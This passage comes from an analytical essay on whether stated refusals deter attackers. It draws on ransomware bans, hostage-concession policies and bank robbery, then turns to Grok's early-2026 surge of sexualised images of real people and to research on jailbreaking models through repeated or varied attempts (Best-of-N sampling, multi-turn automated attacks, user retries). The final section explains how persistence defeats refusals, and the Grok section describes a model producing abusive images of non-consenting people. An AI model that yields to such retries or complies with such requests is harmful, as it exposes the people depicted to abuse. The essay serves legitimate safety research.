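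A law that punished the company for paying could make its vow believable, but the penalty would have to exceed $200,000, or $400,000 if the authorities discovered only half of all secret payments. The company could also keep backups. If these cut the cost of rebuilding to $50,000, refusing would be cheaper than paying and the company wouldn't need a vow. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) uses a mathematical model to show that organisations can deter attackers by investing in backups together. But backups don't help when a criminal threatens to publish stolen data.

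Reputation can also make a vow to refuse more believable. Refusing costs the company $200,000 more than paying, so refusing is worthwhile if it prevents more than two later attacks that would have cost $100,000 each. A government that faces kidnappers every year might gain that much, but a school that expects one attack in a decade would not, because most of the benefit would go to other schools.

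Criminals don't have to be certain of payment. If they think the company will refuse with probability r, an attack is profitable when

(1 − r) × $100,000 > $10,000

which means whenever r is below 0.9. The company must therefore convince them that it is more than 90 per cent likely to refuse. The cheaper the attack is compared with the ransom, the more convincing the vow has to be.

### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

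*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the research organisation RAND, explains that the general American policy began as President Nixon's answer to one question at a press conference in March 1973. The terrorist group Black September had taken two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum, and its demands included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Nixon told reporters that the government would not give in to blackmail. Within hours of hearing this, the kidnappers killed both Americans and a Belgian official.

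The US government has not always kept to its policy of refusing concessions to hostage-takers. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon, where kidnappers seized more people as others came home. Families, employers and other governments have also made concessions to free Americans despite the policy.

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compares groups of countries that make concessions more often with those that make them less often. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers obtained concessions for hostages from each group of countries.

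| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Ten countries reputed to pay, including France, Germany and Italy | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers got concessions slightly more often for Americans than for people from the countries reputed to pay, so anyone judging by results had little reason to believe the American policy. After 2001, they got concessions less often for Americans, as the policy would predict, and the difference may be larger than it looks because governments hide ransom payments.

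Brandt and colleagues used a statistical model to find dates when the average rate of kidnapping changed. They estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more in 1978–2013. According to Jenkins, they think that the United States and Britain avoided an 87 per cent increase after 2001 by refusing to make concessions, and that concessions raised the rate for the ten paying countries by 72 per cent after 2008. But some of that increase may have occurred because al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to capture than Americans or Britons.

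*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the American think tank New America, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. New America compiled a database of 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons.

These totals depend on how many people from each country live and travel in dangerous places, which nobody has measured well. The United States has about five times the population of each of the other three countries, so kidnappers took fewer Americans per head. That could be a sign of deterrence, but Britain and France have similar populations and opposite policies, and kidnappers took almost the same number of people from each.

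The two studies also address different questions. Suppose kidnappers seize any Westerner they can find and use the ransoms to expand. Each payment would then lead to more kidnappings, as Brandt and colleagues found, but the new victims would come from every Western country, so the number from each country would not depend on its own policy. One country's refusal to pay would protect all Westerners slightly, including its own citizens, who would benefit no more than the rest. This would reconcile the main findings, but not the claim that refusal specifically protected Americans and Britons.

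Jenkins gives several reasons to think kidnappers often don't choose victims by nationality. Of the 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in one terrorism database, unknown perpetrators carried out 118, and most of these seem to have been criminal gangs after cash. Some gangs take whomever they can and sell them to terrorist groups. Peter Bergen, a researcher at New America, says in its *Should the U.S. Government Pay Ransom Money?* (2017) that kidnappers don't necessarily know they have taken an American. Secret payments make any real effect of refusal harder to find, because researchers may count a country as refusing when kidnappers know it pays.

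The evidence that refusal endangers people already in captivity is stronger. Jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, compared with 33 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans. ISIS held 16 continental Europeans in Syria and released 14. It murdered three of the four Americans it held there, and the fourth died in captivity. Hostility towards the United States probably explains part of the difference, as Jenkins and New America acknowledge.

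France's experience shows the harm a partly kept promise can do. After a failed rescue in 2010, President Sarkozy promised fewer ransoms and more rescue attempts. France still paid ISIS in 2014, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after the 2010 rescue attempt.

Refusal can also lead kidnappers to choose other victims. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, urban guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping company executives. Companies paid, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's guerrillas, who preferred robbing banks, needed about 30 robberies to collect $1 million, which the Argentines could get from a single kidnapping.

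Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, often with the FBI's help, but ordinary criminals seldom kidnap there because they are likely to go to prison. Reliable pursuit can therefore keep attacks rare even if targets comply, at least when the offender has to stay in contact with the victim's family and collect the money.

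### Bans on paying ransomware gangs

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. In November 2021 North Carolina banned its public bodies from paying the attackers or communicating with them. Mondaq's *To Pay the Ransom or Not to Pay the Ransom?* explains that the ban covers state agencies, local governments, schools and universities, and that legislators hoped it would discourage attacks. A state official quoted in The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* said the law takes the decision "off the table", a step that follows from Schelling's argument. Florida's ban took effect on 1 July 2022, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Ransomware*.

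Comparitech, a technology research site, counted the known attacks on government organisations.

| Year | North Carolina | Florida | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | 8 | 118 |
| 2020 | 3 | 7 | 93 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 | 59 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| 2023 | 2 | 5 | 83 |
| 2024 | 2 | 8 | 88 |

Because attacks in both states fell and rose with the national total, Comparitech concludes that the bans had little effect. It dates both laws to 2021, but Florida's fall to two attacks that year came before its ban. North Carolina's share of national attacks fell from 3.7 per cent in 2019–21 to 2.4 per cent in 2022–24, while Florida's rose from 6.3 per cent in 2019–21 to 7.6 per cent in 2023–24.

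The numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. If North Carolina had kept its earlier share, it would have had about eight attacks after the ban instead of five, and chance often produces a difference that size. Florida's figures are evidence against a very large effect, but either ban could have prevented a few attacks.

Daniel, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments*, also see no clear decrease in attacks on public bodies after such bans. They lead the Ransomware Task Force, a group of security specialists and former officials, and think a general ban would do more harm than good until organisations can recover without paying. Brett Callow, an analyst who favours a complete ban, told K-12 Dive that the state bans are too narrow to support the task force's argument. His objection is fair, because a gang that scans the whole internet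 for vulnerable computers has little reason to find out which ones belong to a county in North Carolina.

Britain plans a broader ban on ransomware payments. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced on 3 December that public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, would not be allowed to pay. The government intends to include the ban, which is not yet law, in its National Security Bill. Medium and large organisations would also have to report attacks. Many central government departments already can't pay, but according to Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting*, the hoped-for deterrent effect is untested.

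### Fewer payments and more attacks

Ransomware victims have become less willing to pay, but attacks have increased. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports estimates by Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28 per cent in 2025, while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50 per cent. The decline in payment seems to have continued. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the share of the company's own clients who paid reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026, and was 15 per cent in cases where criminals only stole data.

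Total payments may not have fallen much. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* gives a 2025 total of $820 million, 8 per cent below 2024. But the 2024 figure includes payments that Chainalysis identified after its first estimate of $813 million, so the first estimates for the two years are nearly equal. With 50 per cent more attacks, the average income per attack would have fallen by about a third.

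Attacks can remain profitable at these rates. In the earlier example, a 28 per cent chance of receiving $100,000 is worth $28,000, nearly three times the cost of the attack. Even a 15 per cent chance is worth $15,000. Victims who still pay are also paying more, and gangs can sell stolen data when a victim doesn't pay.

Easier attacks can also increase the number of victims and lower the share who pay. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how the Akira gang used a single software vulnerability to attack record numbers of medium-sized companies in July and August 2025. Akira's victims paid more often than average, but a gang that can attack easily can include many victims who probably won't pay. Gangs that need a certain income may also attack more targets as fewer victims pay.

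Part of the increase could come from how people count attacks. Gangs generally publish the names of victims who haven't paid, so refusals add to the number of claimed attacks. If the share who pay falls from 40 to 28 per cent, for example, the number who refuse rises by 20 per cent even if the number of attacks stays the same. The increase therefore doesn't show that refusing to pay fails to deter attacks, since there might have been even more without the refusals.

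### Warning bank robbers

Some banks and trade associations have publicised the low takings and high capture rate of bank robberies to correct robbers' overoptimism. This avoids the commitment problem, because those facts will still be true during a robbery. Similarly, a time-locked safe doesn't rely on the teller keeping a promise to refuse, because the teller can't open it.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing thinks such campaigns may work but doubts they will deter people who know a robber who got away with a lot of money. Banks can make the risk of arrest more believable by publicising captures. One American bank paid 166 rewards from 1991 onwards, which led to the capture of 228 offenders at an average cost of just over $3,000. A Massachusetts website showed photographs of the most wanted robbers.

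The strongest claim for warnings also comes from Massachusetts. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists a 2003 press release in which the Massachusetts Bankers Association announced that branches with signs had reported no robberies in 2002. The association was promoting its own programme, and the result means little without the number of branches. At the national rate of about 12 robberies a year per 100 branches, 10 branches without signs would have about a 30 per cent chance of going a year without a robbery, and 50 branches would have about a one in 400 chance. The banks that put up signs may also have taken other precautions, such as asking customers to remove hats and sunglasses, which reduced the robbery rate at Massachusetts branches by 3 per cent.

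### When a stated refusal deters

A stated refusal deters attackers if they hear about it, believe it and take it into account when choosing targets. Many attackers may not meet all three conditions. For example, if 60 per cent of attackers know about a policy, half of those believe it, and half of the believers choose targets by how likely they are to pay, the policy will influence only 15 per cent of attackers.

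People who misuse an AI model can learn its limits by testing it, but a ransomware gang may have to rely on what it has heard about a victim. The British government will tell infrastructure operators whether its ban on ransom payments covers them, but it won't publish a full list. Martin asked how the ban would deter criminals who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and a government spokesperson did not respond (*UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, 2026). Criminals will still know that hospitals, schools and councils can't pay. For other organisations, secrecy may have an advantage. Daniel and colleagues expect criminals to prefer targets they know are exempt, and a secret list makes those targets harder to identify. A secret list would probably give many companies weak protection, while a public list would protect some of them better and lead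 to more attacks on the rest.

Attackers may also doubt an announced policy. In *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, 72 per cent of state and local government organisations had paid a ransom, more than in any other sector. A gang that knows this may expect a council newly banned from paying to find a way to pay. Daniel and colleagues warn that criminals may test a ban by attacking services that a government can't allow to fail. The harm could therefore rise before it falls, and the government would be under most pressure to make an exception just when criminals were watching for one. Even a real refusal can be hard to recognise. When a jihadist group in Syria freed the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in 2014 after Qatar negotiated his release, everyone involved denied paying a ransom, but many people suspected a deal.

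Some attackers believe a policy of refusal and don't care. *Four Myths About Ransoms* gives the example of Hervé Gourdel, a French hiker whom kidnappers in Algeria beheaded in 2014, although France was widely rumoured to pay ransoms. They wanted a victim for a propaganda video more than money. Jenkins adds that terrorists sometimes make demands they expect a government to reject, so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government. A known policy of refusal may even help such groups.

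## Grok's image editing as a case of open compliance

In the first days of 2026, Grok, the chatbot on X (formerly Twitter), often complied when users asked it to turn a stranger's photograph into a sexualised image, and it posted the results in public. Users could therefore see that it was likely to comply, whereas a ransomware gang often has to guess whether a victim will pay. Over nine days, Grok posted 14 times as many images of all kinds as in the previous nine. But it had already been complying for months, so the increase alone is not strong evidence that compliance attracts misuse.

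### From a new button to a paywall

Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that rates technology for families, dates this use of Grok to the summer of 2025. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing from the European research organisation AI Forensics, reports that requests increased throughout December. On 29 December, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*, X launched a tool for editing posted pictures with one click. Two days later Elon Musk, whose company xAI made Grok and owned X, shared pictures that Grok had altered, including one of himself, and interest rose sharply.

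X at first blamed its users, and on 3 January it threatened suspension and legal consequences for people who made illegal images. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports no change to Grok at that point. On 9 January X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. This restriction applied to subscribers too, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), but it did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

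### What the written rules said

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since January of that year, formally barred users from depicting real people "in a pornographic manner" and from sexualising children, and warned that offenders could lose their accounts.

The rule about adults had a gap, because an edited picture of someone in swimwear may not count as pornographic. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that xAI presented Grok as less restrictive than its rivals and had added a "Spicy Mode" that allowed partial nudity. Belanger's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* reports that xAI, in its published instructions to the model, set no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content and told it to assume good intent. The company has since closed the gap in SpaceXSI's *Acceptable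 Use Policy* (2026), the current version under its new name, which expressly forbids undressing real people.

Users could judge what Grok would allow from its public replies rather than from the written rule. AI Forensics found that a plain request was enough, without a jailbreak. X therefore resembled a bank that hands over money at the counter and promises to call the police, but X's promise was weaker because it covered only illegal content. X was also slow to remove some of the worst material. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in one sample were still on X on 15 January.

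### Counting the images

That sample came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023 over its earlier research on X. The group drew 20,000 images at random from the 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them (65 per cent) as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting estimate as 3,002,712 sexualised images in total.

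Sampling error could shift CCDH's total of 3 million sexualised images by only about 30,000 either way, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the definition and the classifier. CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample, which gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. SpaceDaily points out that CCDH did not say how many of the 3 million images were made without the consent of the person pictured.

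Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) made a separate count for the New York Times in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Using data from an analytics company, they found that Grok posted 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

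Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed everything the Grok account posted over 24 hours in the week of 5 January. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Oh identified about 6,700 images an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying". The other five leading websites averaged 79 an hour. If that means 79 on each site, Grok posted about 17 times as many as all five together. Heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats 79 as the combined figure for the five sites, which would mean Grok posted about 85 times as many. Neither ratio includes images that people made with private apps and never posted.

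*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) reports a much lower figure from later in the year. The study collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and one researcher reviewed them all. The researcher confirmed that in 1,526 cases, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,041, a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok produced it. Excluding the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94 per cent.

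| Source | Period | What it counted | Share of Grok's images | Number per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | Not estimated |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 8,300 |
| Oh | 24 hours in the week of 5 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | Not estimated | 6,700 |
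| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok granted | 3% | Not estimated |

The figures from the surge agree more closely than they appear to. In AI Forensics' sample, women made up 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire, or about 43 per cent of all the images, which is close to the newspaper's 41 per cent. CCDH's share is higher at least partly because it includes men. The hourly rates differ by less than a factor of two, although Oh's covers one day and the others are averages over more than a week.

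The 3 per cent figure measures something narrower. A picture of a consenting adult in swimwear would count for CCDH but not for Fontana and colleagues. They also couldn't examine 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, perhaps because X had removed some for being abusive. Even if all the missing images had been abusive, the share would still have been below 6 per cent.

### After the restrictions

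All of Fontana and colleagues' data come from after the restrictions, so they decline to say whether abuse rose or fell, but it probably fell. If explicit abuse had been as rare in early January as in their data, fewer than one in twenty of the images that CCDH called sexualised would have come from an explicit request about a real person. That is hard to believe because 95 per cent of the posts addressed to Grok in AI Forensics' sample were replies to somebody else's post.

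AI Forensics allows a more direct comparison because it used the same measure in both periods. People in minimal attire appeared in about half of Grok's images in late December and in fewer than 10 per cent by 13–14 January. X announced its wider restriction only on 14 January, so the drop may be due to safeguards it introduced earlier, or the paywall may have changed who was requesting images.

Verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22 per cent of Grok's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If they had carried on at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the paywall alone would have cut the total by 78 per cent. The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from 53 to 10 per cent, so the number of those images would have fallen by about 96 per cent. The real reduction is unknown without a comparable count of all the images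 Grok posted in mid-January.

Even a fall that large would not show that refusal deterred anyone, because every figure in the table leaves out the requests that Grok refused. For the same reason, part of the surge in images could have come from fewer refusals rather than more requests.

A few persistent users were responsible for a disproportionate share of the remaining abuse. Of the 19,998 users in Fontana and colleagues' data, 839 obtained at least one of the confirmed images. The 170 who did so more than once accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and the nine most active for 20 per cent. Restrictions that deterred casual users first would produce this pattern, but a small group may have been just as dominant in early January, for which nobody has published the same breakdown.

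### Demand before the tool

People were asking strangers for such images long before X added its editing tool. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied a board for adult requests on the anonymous message site 4chan between November 2024 and September 2025. They collected 42,234 threads and read the opening posts of a random 1,000. Of these, 86.1 per cent asked for fake sexual images of real people, mostly private individuals. At that rate, users started about 36,000 such threads in 48 weeks, or a little over 100 a day.

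This demand also continued after a major supplier closed. In the spring of 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime, and MrDeepfakes, a large site devoted to them, closed a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro predicted what activity on the 4chan board would have been without these events, using a weighted mix of other adult boards whose activity had followed a similar trend. The board actually received about 3,300 more posts a week than predicted. That estimate is shaky, since 4chan had been offline for 11 days just before the vote and only nine other boards were available for comparison, but it gives no sign that demand fell.

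*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a second study of the same board, counted 16,876 individual requests in 41 days from late January to early March 2026, or about 410 a day. Other users answered at least 22.6 per cent of them. Because the study covers a period after Grok's surge, it can't establish what people wanted beforehand. CCDH estimated that Grok posted about 273,000 sexualised images a day during the surge, more than 600 times the board's daily number of requests.

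Grok therefore did far more than serve people who would otherwise have asked on 4chan. Some of its users may have come from commercial apps, whose customers outsiders can't count, and one person could ask Grok for dozens of images in an evening. Even so, many of its users probably wouldn't have looked for such a service if X hadn't offered them one.

Cui and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a willing supplier attracts requests. Regular providers of images started all five of the board's busiest threads, and requests peaked when the most prolific provider opened new threads. But some of those requests might have appeared in other threads anyway, and providers may choose to post when the board is busy.

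### What set off the surge

Lawfare attributes the surge to compliance, arguing that requests spiked once it became clear what Grok would do. It cites Oh's figure, which counts images rather than requests. Compliance was necessary, since a model that always refused would have produced none of these images. But it can't explain the timing by itself, because Grok had complied since the summer. At the end of December, more people knew about it and could use it more easily.

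Price doesn't explain the timing of the surge either, since people without a subscription could already use Grok before it. Cui and colleagues also cite apps that charge as little as $0.06 an image. Still, a free service spares users from finding such an app and giving it their payment details, and those steps may deter more people than the six-cent price does.

Convenience is a stronger explanation, because the one-click button was new. Fontana and colleagues describe the older process as four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, making the image and publishing it somewhere else. Grok had already reduced these steps to one public reply, so the button made the process slightly easier and much more visible.

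The newspaper's counts allow a rough test of whether the button alone was enough to produce this volume. The 311,762 images posted before Musk's posts include those from 29 and 30 December, when the button already existed. Even if all of them came from those two days, the average would have been 156,000 a day, compared with about 489,000 a day from 31 December to 8 January. Daily volume therefore at least tripled after Musk's posts. Promotion is an obvious explanation, but a popular new feature can also take a few days to spread, and many more people learned about this one from news coverage of the scandal.

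Public display probably helped, because each reply showed onlookers that Grok complied and because users could humiliate someone directly beneath that person's own post. Like compliance, though, display was not new. Use of X had also risen, with its head of product reporting record engagement in early January, but a busier site would hardly produce 14 times as many images.

Most likely, the button and the publicity set off the surge, and Grok's compliance let it continue. The case is good evidence that misuse can grow enormously when people learn that a service complies and can use it without effort. It is much weaker evidence about compliance that few people know of or that takes work to exploit.

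### Comparisons that would separate the causes

X made its changes in stages, which could help separate their effects. The paywall of 9 January raised the price for non-subscribers but not for existing subscribers. If requests for sexualised images fell only among non-subscribers over the next few days, price would be the likely reason. A similar fall among existing subscribers would suggest another cause, such as bad publicity or unannounced safeguards.

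The restriction of 14 January is a better test of compliance because, for existing subscribers, Grok began to refuse while the price, the button and the public replies stayed the same. Counting how many of these subscribers asked for such images each day, and how often, including refused requests, would separate the deterrent effect of refusals from the retries they prompted. The earlier argument about who sends a request applies to people who subscribed after 9 January, since they may have done so to make these images.

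Data from Grok's app and website, where users can make images in private, could show the effect of public display. Hourly counts before and after Musk's posts could show the effect of promotion, especially if the counts were separated for people who saw the posts and similar people who did not. Letting a random group of accounts make abusive images would be indefensible, so records of past changes are likely to be the best evidence available.

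Most of those records belong to the company. Outsiders can collect public replies, but they can't see private requests, when someone subscribed, or which posts that person had viewed. Fontana and colleagues applied to X in late 2025 for research access under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and X turned them down.

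## Repeated attempts after an AI model refuses

If an AI model only refuses, the user can ask again a few seconds later. Because models generate text partly at random, even an identical request can get a different answer the second time. How much this weakens refusal depends on how the chance of success varies across requests.

### What repetition achieves

If each try at a request independently has probability p of working, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1/3, ten tries all fail less than 2 per cent of the time, and a hundred tries almost never all fail.

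But a model doesn't treat all requests alike. Suppose that p follows a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, in which the share of requests with p below any value x is √x. A tenth of requests then have less than a 1 per cent chance per try, and nearly three in ten have a better than even chance. The average is still 1/3. The share of requests that fail n times in a row is now

2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 × … × 2n/(2n + 1)

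which is roughly 0.89/√n when n is large.

| Refusals so far (n) | Requests still failing if every p is 1/3 | Requests still failing if p varies | Chance that the next try works if p varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27% | 4.3% |
| 100 | Practically none | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 2.8% | 0.05% |

Easy requests succeed early, so those that remain are increasingly hard. After the first few attempts, an attacker has to roughly quadruple the number of attempts to halve the number of requests that still fail.

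The last column, which equals 1/(2n + 3), falls with each refusal because a refusal is a sign that the request is a hard one. At some point another try is no longer worth the money, whereas in the earlier calculation with fixed odds, nobody who started ever gave up. Someone who would gain $50 from a success and spends $1 on each try should stop after 24 refusals, and 18 per cent of such people would end up with nothing. At 9 cents a try, which is about what Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) paid to attack OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, they should stop after 277 refusals, and only 5 per cent would end up with nothing.

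### Success rates over many tries

Hughes and colleagues took 159 harmful requests and sent each one to the leading models of 2024 in up to 10,000 slightly different versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6 per cent of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered. It complied at least once with 41 per cent of them within 100 tries and with 78 per cent within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89 per cent within 10,000 tries. Over 500 tries, varying the requests worked on at least three times as many of them as exact repetition did.

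Those percentages are out of date, since companies have replaced all of these models. But repeating an identical request can still expose a weakness that a single test misses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and none succeeded on a single try. When they sent each request 100 times unchanged, half succeeded at least once.

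An AI evaluator produced the figure of one half, while a cruder evaluator that only searched for refusal phrases produced a figure of 100 per cent. Repeated attempts give the evaluator, as well as the model, more chances to make a mistake. If each request were tried 100 times, an evaluator that wrongly counted 1 per cent of harmless answers as successes would record a success for 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never gave any real help.

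Hughes and colleagues also noticed that success rose with the number of tries in a regular way, close to

−log(average success rate) = a × n^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model. When most requests succeed, the left-hand side is close to the share that still fail. A relationship of this form is a power law. It is puzzling at first, because the failure rate for any single request should fall exponentially, which is much faster.

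*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) solved the puzzle using the same data. Each request followed the exponential curve, but the average followed a power law because a few requests had extremely low chances of success, and these dominated the average once the easier ones had succeeded. The paper proved that a power law appears only if the values of p are spread in a particular way near zero. A Beta distribution has that spread, and its first parameter gives b, so b is 0.5 in the example above. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't fit the power law. Every request to it eventually succeeded, so it had no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

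If success rates change predictably with the number of tries, a company can test a model a hundred times and forecast how likely a much more persistent attacker is to succeed. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assumed a Beta distribution and used results from 100 tries to predict success rates at 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12 points.

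*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that there is a clean power law. In Biroli's experiments, b rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 within a thousand, with no sign of levelling off. A forecast with a fixed b would therefore overstate how many requests still fail for a very persistent attacker. Biroli's predictions of the share of requests still failing after as many as 10,000 tries were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for the Beta method.

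Biroli tested only small open models, mostly with a kind of access that customers of a commercial service don't have. A human check found that only 14 per cent of the answers the main automated judge had flagged on one model were harmful, but the rising b also appeared under a stricter judge. The disagreement matters little to somebody deciding whether to try again, because on either account the first few tries achieve the most and some requests still fail after a great many.

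### Early success and the value of persisting

Tests on models from 2026 also find that success tends to come early. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used automated attacks to put 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models. The most successful attack reacted to the model's replies and could go through up to three steps, each of which might involve several messages. Against Fable 5, 247 of 477 successes came at the first step. Against its successor, Fable 5.1, 364 of 670 did. (These counts differ from Franco's totals of confirmed jailbreaks, 393 and 685, so the proportions are more useful than the numbers.)

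The first step worked on about 3.2 per cent of requests to Fable 5, and the two later steps each worked on about 1.5 per cent of the requests that remained. One would expect this drop if requests differ in difficulty. An attacker with thousands of interchangeable requests gets about twice as much from each step by dropping a refused request and starting another. An attacker who needs one particular answer can't switch requests, but taking three steps instead of one nearly doubles their chance of success.

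Franco also tested a method that sent a single message and never followed up, and comparing the two methods suggests that persistence helps more against some models than others. Against Fable 5, the single message worked on 0.4 per cent of requests and the three-step attack on 5.0 per cent. Against Fable 5.1, they worked on 7.6 and 8.8 per cent, so following up added very little. However, the methods differ in more than persistence, and Franco used different AI models to attack Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attack was also limited to three steps, so the results don't show what hundreds of steps would achieve.

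### What people do after a refusal

Automated attacks show what persistence could achieve, but most people don't run them. The best evidence on ordinary behaviour comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations between OpenAI's models and people who got free access in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied 275,635 story requests from WildChat. The models refused about 23 per cent of the explicit requests, which were mostly sexual, and 1.9 per cent of the rest.

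After a model refused a sensitive request, 17 per cent of next requests repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8 per cent after it answered one. Refusal therefore roughly doubled exact repetition, but the effect on volume was small. If models refuse 23 per cent of explicit requests and each refusal raises the chance of a repeat by 9 percentage points, refusals add about 2 repeats for every 100 explicit requests. This estimate leaves out people who reworded the request. The figures also don't show how many people gave up, because those people sent no next request to count.

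For the average user, about 36 per cent of repeated attempts got past the refusal. Among people who tried both ways, 28 per cent succeeded in a new conversation and only 7 per cent in the one where the model had already refused. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in older models. Attacks succeeded within five turns in 54.7 per cent of conversations overall, but in only 6.6 per cent of those that began with a refusal. The paper attributes the difference to the earlier refusal influencing the model's later answers in the same conversation. Part of the difference must have another cause, because requests that a model refuses at once are also likely to be harder to get answered.

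Pressing a model to change its position may have become less effective. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 60 models in nine situations where a user pushes back and found that newer models held their position more often than older ones.

Two other results from the story requests suggest that retries are only a small part of the misuse that refusals affect. First, 83 per cent of initial jailbreak attempts came at the start of a series of related requests, before any refusal in that series. These users had presumably learned to expect a refusal, from experience or from other people, and prepared for it. Second, users who wrote both explicit and other stories made 1.78 times as many versions of the explicit ones. The ratio was still 1.54 where the model had refused nothing, so most of the extra requests came from interest in the subject, and users would have made them under a policy of compliance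 too.

This evidence concerns people writing fiction, many of whom meant no harm. A fraudster who stands to make money might be much more persistent. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, found that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with innocent motives. Users generally preferred a partial answer, which covered the topic but gave no usable detail, to a flat refusal. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether annoyed users try again or leave.

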